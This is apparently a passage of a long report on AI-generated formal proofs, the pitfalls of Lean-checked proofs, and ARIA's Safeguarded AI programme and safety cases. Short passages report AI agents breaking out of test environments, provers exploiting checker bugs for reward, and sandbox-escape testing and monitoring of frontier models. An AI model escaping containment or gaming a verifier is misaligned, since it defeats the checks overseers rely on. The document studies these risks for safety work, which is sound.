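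A 3% failure rate would be terrible for a safety device but is tolerable for a prover, because the verifier reports which functions remain unproved, and engineers can prove those by hand or rewrite them. An ordinary AI coding tool gives no such warning when it gets a function wrong. This is one of the best practical arguments for having AI write proofs, as long as the verifier is sound and the specification matches what people intended.

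Models also did worse when they received a description in ordinary English alongside the formal specification. The combined score fell from 87.3% to 86.6% in Dafny and from 46.8% to 37.8% in Rust. For these tasks, at least, the formal specification already contained what the models needed, though someone had to write it first.

A benchmark task is usually a short program. In a real system, each function relies on others, so a prover has to work out what the surrounding code guarantees and use lemmas someone else wrote. The 2026 thesis therefore also used Dalek Bench, in which a model has to complete or repair Lean proofs in an existing codebase. The proofs for 20 network formats and the work on Signal are also attempts to move beyond isolated exercises.

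The seL4 project's proof took 11 person-years for 10,000 lines of code, or almost two hours of expert work per line. At that rate, a system of ten million lines would need 11,000 person-years, which no company would pay for. If AI cut the work by a factor of a thousand, the same job would take 11 person-years. This calculation assumes that the effort per line stays the same as a system grows, and that people would know what to specify for all ten million lines.

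### How a checked proof can mislead

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company's commentary on OpenAI's August release, discusses what Lean's kernel does not cover. One gap is added axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Suppose that someone adds the axiom that a + b never exceeds 2,147,483,647. Lean will then accept a proof that the original midpoint program is correct. It will also accept a proof that 0 = 1, because the axiom contradicts ordinary arithmetic. Lean can list every axiom that a proof uses, so a careful reader will catch this, but only by asking for the list and reading it.

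Altered definitions are harder to notice. A file about the water tank might contain the theorem "the level is always safe" but define a safe level, hundreds of lines earlier, as below 10 or above 5. Every number meets that definition, so the kernel would accept the proof and the theorem would look right even if the tank could overflow.

The checker may also have a bug, even if it is as small as Lean's kernel. Some proofs let compiled code do a long calculation, which means the compiler must be trusted too. Bugs become more dangerous when a prover trains against the checker, since an exploit earns the same reward as a real proof. Running the finished proof through an independently written checker reduces the risk, because the same bug is unlikely to be in both.

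The Navier–Stokes proof has another kind of mismatch. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof of the same theorem, but the proof Lean checked is not the one in the paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker, because it needs five, and its proof is different. The paper and the code also use different bounds for the effect of pressure.

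They also reproduced the problem with school algebra. They gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1 and the expression is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A user who thought the Lean proof confirmed the original argument would have been mistaken.

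Bastounis and colleagues did not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, and Hansen told journalists that the Lean code probably reflects a solution. OpenAI said that its models may have found two distinct proofs. A mismatch between the English and Lean proofs is a serious defect for mathematicians, who read proofs to understand why a theorem is true, but it matters much less to a safety engineer. If there is a formal proof that a tank cannot overflow, and the formal model describes the tank, nobody needs an English version of the argument.

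But the engineer depends completely on the translation of the statement, the part that people still usually check. Slides from the Topos Institute (2026) list four challenges for large-scale autoformalisation, including whether the formal version is the same as the original and whether the proof proves what it should. The slides also note that people had checked or corrected the translations behind the impressive results of 2025.

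Bastounis and colleagues proved that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, even harder than the halting problem. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, so some statements will always need a person's judgement. But the theorem concerns a method that would work for every possible text, and people often resolve an ambiguity in a particular text by asking the person who wrote it.

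### What follows for safety

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to take over the search for proofs, and they were largely right. Proofs now take much less effort to produce, which reduces one of the obstacles that the 2015 survey raised. Some of the critics' evidence is also dated, including Dickson's point about self-driving cars.

How much this helps depends on how much of the work was proof. If finding proofs accounts for 90% of the cost of a verified operating system, free proofs cut the total cost by 90%. If it accounts for only 10% of the cost of a verified medical device, because most of the money goes on measurements of patients, they save only 10%. The water tank is an extreme case, because its proof takes four lines and a perfect prover would not help the engineers find out whether disturbances ever exceed 0.1.

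The most ambitious world model in the 2024 framework would follow provably from the laws of physics. A correct proof that Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound would strengthen the foundations of such a model, but it would do little to help anyone build a usable model of a memory chip, let alone a human cell. Many physicists consider the question barely relevant to their work because the theory's predictions already match measurements.

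Mathematicians can also choose their problems. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published what it considered the best results, but an engineer who needs a proof about one reactor cannot substitute a different theorem. Omohundro would answer that engineers can change the reactor until a proof exists. This is an advantage over pure mathematics, where nobody can redesign the Navier–Stokes equations, but it only applies to things people build.

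The supporters' best reply is that AI will also help write the models and specifications. Szegedy expected one system to produce the formal specification, the program and the proof together, and in the interview *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* he presents autoformalisation as a path to AI safety. There is some evidence that AI can help formalise physics. *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026) reports using ChatGPT and Claude to prepare and check a Lean formalisation of a standard method that approximates a fluid with a finite number of equations. The references include similar work on plasmas.

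These projects do what Omohundro hoped for when he proposed translating textbooks, but they do not establish that the equations fit a particular machine. A real pipe, for example, is three-dimensional and may be cracked. The evidence is weaker still for specifications, as Zhang and Zhai's tests showed.

Making proofs easier to produce can also help indirectly, because people can use them to test a draft specification. An engineer with a specification for sorting can use the prover to check whether returning an empty list always satisfies it. If the prover finds a proof, the specification is too weak. The engineer in charge of the tank can use it to find out how large a disturbance the design will tolerate, and therefore which measurement deserves the most effort. A prover that could run such checks in minutes would let people try hundreds of drafts, although someone would still have to think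 of checking the empty list.

People would also have to judge the answers, and the October release suggests how hard that could become. OpenAI published a roughly 40-page guide to its manuscripts, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, found even the list of summaries overwhelming. Buzzard could set aside the 23 manuscripts he did not find relevant, but engineers responsible for a power grid would have to judge every assumption about how it behaves.

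## What happened when the idea was funded: ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Proofs can make AI safer only if somebody builds provable systems before much more powerful AI arrives, and if companies then choose to use them. The British programme Safeguarded AI aimed to show that both were possible. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body modelled on America's DARPA, launched it in April 2024 with £59 million, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024). ARIA has since dropped the plan to train a special AI and shifted most of the programme's practical work towards cybersecurity.

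### The plan of early 2024

David Dalrymple, one of the authors of the 2024 framework, designed the programme and became its director. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed using existing AI to build gatekeepers for particular jobs, such as balancing an electricity grid. AI models of roughly human ability would help experts to write a mathematical model of the grid, and people would audit every change to it. Other AI models would train a controller and search for a proof about it. Before anyone used the controller, a small proof checker would have to confirm a statement of this form:

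for every plausible starting condition, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most p.

In one example, the unsafe outcome is that the AI controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing, and p is 1 in 10,000. This baseline is too weak for a power grid, which would soon fail if nobody ran it. A controller that blacked out half the country would meet the specification, because the same people would have lost power anyway. Engineers would have to compare the controller with the grid's present operators instead.

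Dalrymple divided the programme into three areas, each of which was a reply to a common objection.

| Area | What it would produce | Objection it would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A language for world models, specifications and proofs, and software to check them | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world |
| Machine learning | AI that writes the models, finds the proofs and trains controllers that pass | Provably safe AI could not compete economically |
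| Applications | A verified system in everyday use at a real organisation | Companies would use ordinary AI anyway |

The applications had to be problems that scientists already understood and could measure, and whose outcomes did not depend too sensitively on starting conditions. These criteria exclude most of the cases that Dickson called hopeless. A success with an electricity grid would therefore have been little evidence that the approach could work for brains or new viruses, though it would have been worth a lot of money. Dalrymple wanted at least one demonstration in a field where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

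He also hoped that success would change what governments and companies were willing to agree to. In his simplified model, the main players choose whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the worst dangers have passed. He suggested that they could agree if this period lasted less than 15 years and the restricted systems meanwhile produced more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. Agreement would then be a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by leaving while the others stayed. But the players might still not reach it, because each has to expect the others to join.

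### Cancelling the machine-learning area

ARIA planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the budget, to a single new non-profit that would do all the machine-learning work. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA's June call for proposals, barred for-profit companies and universities from hosting the work and required applicants to find at least £3.6 million elsewhere. It also required world-class cybersecurity. Dalrymple had warned that this research, if it succeeded, would make AI less prone to accidents but easier to misuse. ARIA was to choose two to four application areas by July 2026, and the teams were to deliver products or real pilot projects by the end of 2027.

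Applications closed on 1 October 2025, but ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said he had told colleagues he would probably choose none of the applicants. The agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and Dalrymple quickly agreed. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, including in evaluations by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. He now thought many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive "by default".

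ARIA changed the applications area a few months later. It had set aside £5.4 million for the area's first phase, in which teams would study what users needed, collect data and design tests, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page in 2024. ARIA let those projects finish but dropped the next call, which would have funded applications in the physical world, and made cybersecurity the main focus.

The applications were supposed to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. This plan assumed that developers might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available. ARIA wrote on its *Safeguarded AI* page, as it appeared in June 2026, that events had proved the assumption wrong. A gatekeeper can still protect a power company that chooses to install one, but it can't restrain a user who has direct access to an equally powerful model.

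### A new director and a new thesis

In spring 2026, after almost three years in charge, Dalrymple handed the programme to Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start. He stayed on as a technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) gives three years as the usual length of a director's appointment, so the handover alone does not suggest that the programme was in trouble.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, Ammann gave two reasons for the new direction in May 2026. First, AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million into tools. Second, timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient to advanced AI. Dalrymple had told The Guardian that the world "may not have time" to prepare for the risks of advanced AI (Milmo, 2026, *Humanity 'may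 not have time' to prepare for risks posed by AI*).

The tools are now meant for many AI agents working in parallel. Ammann wants a shared database that accepts a theorem only if it comes with a valid proof. Thousands of agents could then build on one another's results without trusting one another. She also argues that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the money pays for software that helps people audit them. This software might show an engineer an odd case that a draft specification permits, much as TiCoder does for small programs.

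Work on physical systems, such as energy, transport and medical devices, remains a later aim in the new thesis. According to the thesis, ARIA may open another call for applications in 2027. The programme is due to end that December.

### Eight weeks to build, prove and attack

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals dated 20 May, offers £20 million to test whether AI can make verified software practical at scale. ARIA planned to fund three to six "Blue Teams", at roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one "Red Team" of attackers. Possible targets include the defences around critical infrastructure and the software that runs AI models. Dalrymple's favourite was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send data over the internet instead of through dedicated wires.

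The work runs in cycles of eight weeks:

1. For six weeks, a Blue Team builds a component and proves that it has stated security properties.
2. For one week, the Red Team tries to break it, having been able to watch all the work.
3. In the last week, the Blue Team studies the attacks and chooses a new target with ARIA.

This schedule depends almost entirely on AI. ARIA estimates that verifying the seL4 kernel's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or around 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, a typical Blue Team of two to four people would verify between 80 and 160 lines in six weeks. Even on Fisher and colleagues' lower estimate of the effort required, the team would verify only a few hundred. ARIA expects teams to spend up to £200,000 on computing in each cycle to verify code far faster.

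The attacks may be a weaker test than the ones in HACMS, where hackers had six weeks for each attempt. In ARIA's programme, one Red Team has a week to test every Blue Team's system, though it will also have AI to help.

ARIA wants the attacks because a proof can rest on a faulty specification or assumption. But the call excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems, corrupt a supplier's software or measure a machine's physical emissions. ARIA estimates that the attacks the call covers account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. Perfect proofs everywhere would therefore leave more than half of the losses, although defenders could then concentrate on the attacks that cause them.

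### What the funded projects have produced

Applicants for the first Blue Teams were due to be told by 31 July 2026 whether they had been selected, and the teams were due to start on 1 September. On 12 November, ARIA was still promising on its *Safeguarded AI* page to announce the winners "in the coming months". By then it had opened a second, rolling call for Blue Teams, and the first batch of applicants was due to get decisions on 30 November. Teams from that batch will have at most a year before the projects end in November 2027, which is enough for about six cycles. ARIA had not published any results from the attacks.

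In the tools area, ARIA is funding 22 theory projects, listed on its *Safeguarded AI* researchers page. Together they are supposed to produce a single definition, about as long as a dissertation, of the languages for models, specifications and proofs. The 2025 timetable set the deadline for September 2026. In April 2026, two of the project leaders, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper on combining certificates of stability for the parts of a system into one for the whole. This is the same idea as the 2015 agenda's plan to verify a car module by module, applied to systems that change continuously.

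The most concrete progress ARIA has described outside theory is in medicine supply. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses for verified AI. It is now working with companies to build and test some of them. This is useful preparation, but it is a long way from a verified AI system that decides where medicines go.

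### Two readings of the change

Supporters can say that the programme became easier. ARIA had expected to pay for an AI that could use its tools, but general-purpose models turned out to be good enough at much of the work. Spending £18 million to train a specialist model would have been wasteful if general-purpose models were about to overtake it. ARIA also expects to benefit from competition between AI companies. If its tools are free and give a reliable signal of success, the companies may train their models to use them better.

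This is convincing for the search for proofs, where AI has improved enormously, but less so for the rest of the cancelled area's planned work. AI would also have had to turn data and scientific papers into models of the world, and language models still often write incomplete specifications even for short pieces of code. It would also have had to train controllers that are easy to verify, using methods that perform better than ordinary ones. Better theorem provers do not show that anyone can do this for a power grid.

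A critic can answer that ARIA kept the mathematics and gave up the original claim about AI safety. In 2024 the programme hoped to show that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. Its main practical goal in 2026 is software that is harder to hack. Such software protects its owner against an attack by AI, but does not check what the AI does elsewhere, such as persuading people or designing a virus. The programme also now depends on the AI itself. Ammann's open questions include how well methods for making AI reliable will keep working as it advances, and whether leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". A proof can be checked without trusting the AI that found it, but an engineer who asks the same AI for help with the specification has to trust it at least a little.

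Critics seem to have the better case about the programme's purpose, since ARIA says the conditions for its original strategy have not held. But the programme provides little evidence about whether gatekeepers work, because ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area before the main research began and the large physical demonstrations never started. The programme does show that a research plan meant to last until 2027 was out of date by late 2025. That should worry anyone who expects to finish the much larger job of verifying world models before superhuman AI arrives.

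### Whether verified AI can compete

The cancelled area was also meant to answer the objection that verified AI cannot compete with unverified AI. A company that writes models and proofs must spend money and time that its rivals can use to improve their products. In January 2026 Dalrymple warned that economic pressure could lead companies to deploy powerful AI before the science of safety had caught up, according to DigiconAsia's *UK AI expert warns of accelerating safety risks* (2026).

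Skalse and colleagues had replied in 2024 that the cost can be spread over many systems. Suppose, with invented figures, that thorough testing costs £10 million for every new system. Formal verification costs £100 million once, for tools, models and specifications, and then £2 million per system. The totals for n systems are

testing: 10n; verification: 100 + 2n,

so verification is cheaper from the 13th system onwards. But if each system also needed £9 million of new modelling and measurements, verification would cost £11 million per system and never catch up. The reply works where people can reuse the same model, as with a hundred controllers for similar water tanks. It is much weaker for a general assistant that enters a new setting every week.

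Public money helps with the fixed cost. No company wants to pay £100 million for tools that its competitors will also use, and ARIA's tools will be free for anyone. This is probably the best economic argument for the programme in its new form. However, the comparison assumes that the rival tests its systems thoroughly, and a rival that does little testing is cheaper than both.

Dalrymple's other answer was to sell to customers who need guarantees. The operator of a power grid may refuse to use AI at all without one, whereas an advertising company can tolerate a system that is sometimes wrong. Where customers require a guarantee, a verified system competes with the methods already in use, which are often slow and expensive, so it could win without regulation. But general-purpose AI, which people worry about most, sells very well without proofs.

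### What developers and governments accept as evidence

For general-purpose AI, a requirement for proof would probably have to come from developers' own standards or from the law. OpenAI and others have started to use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case can contain a formal proof, but it can also rest on tests and expert judgement.

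OpenAI published guidelines for safer training on 29 September 2026, after several of its AI agents broke out of their test environments. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unplanned behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the evidence the company relies on in practice. A model has to pass one safety review before it moves from closed research to use by employees, and another before its release. Reviewers consider how the model behaves in tests, how easily monitors can follow its reasoning, and whether OpenAI's strongest models can escape from the sandbox, the sealed environment in which they train.

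Neither California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act nor the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act appears to require a mathematical proof of safety, and no leading developer appears to require one before it releases a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company's practices fit both, through procedures for assessing and reducing severe risks. At the start of December, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies should have to show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of ability, as reported in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They did not specify who would enforce this. For the first such level, they wanted the test to be how well people can monitor the model.

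The British government is also spending more on testing than on proof. In October 2026 it promised another £120 million for its AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is about twice Safeguarded AI's whole budget.

Proofs are most likely to enter a developer's safety case through the sandbox. OpenAI contains its models by isolating them with virtual machines and cutting the whole cluster off from the internet, and it tests this containment by having other models attack it. Proving that a program can't send data out of a virtual machine is a problem about software and hardware, much like the one seL4's developers solved when they isolated a hostile camera system on a helicopter. A Blue Team could attempt such a proof, since ARIA's call covers the software that runs AI models.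 The proof would support the part of the safety case about containment, but testers would still have to assess the model's own behaviour.
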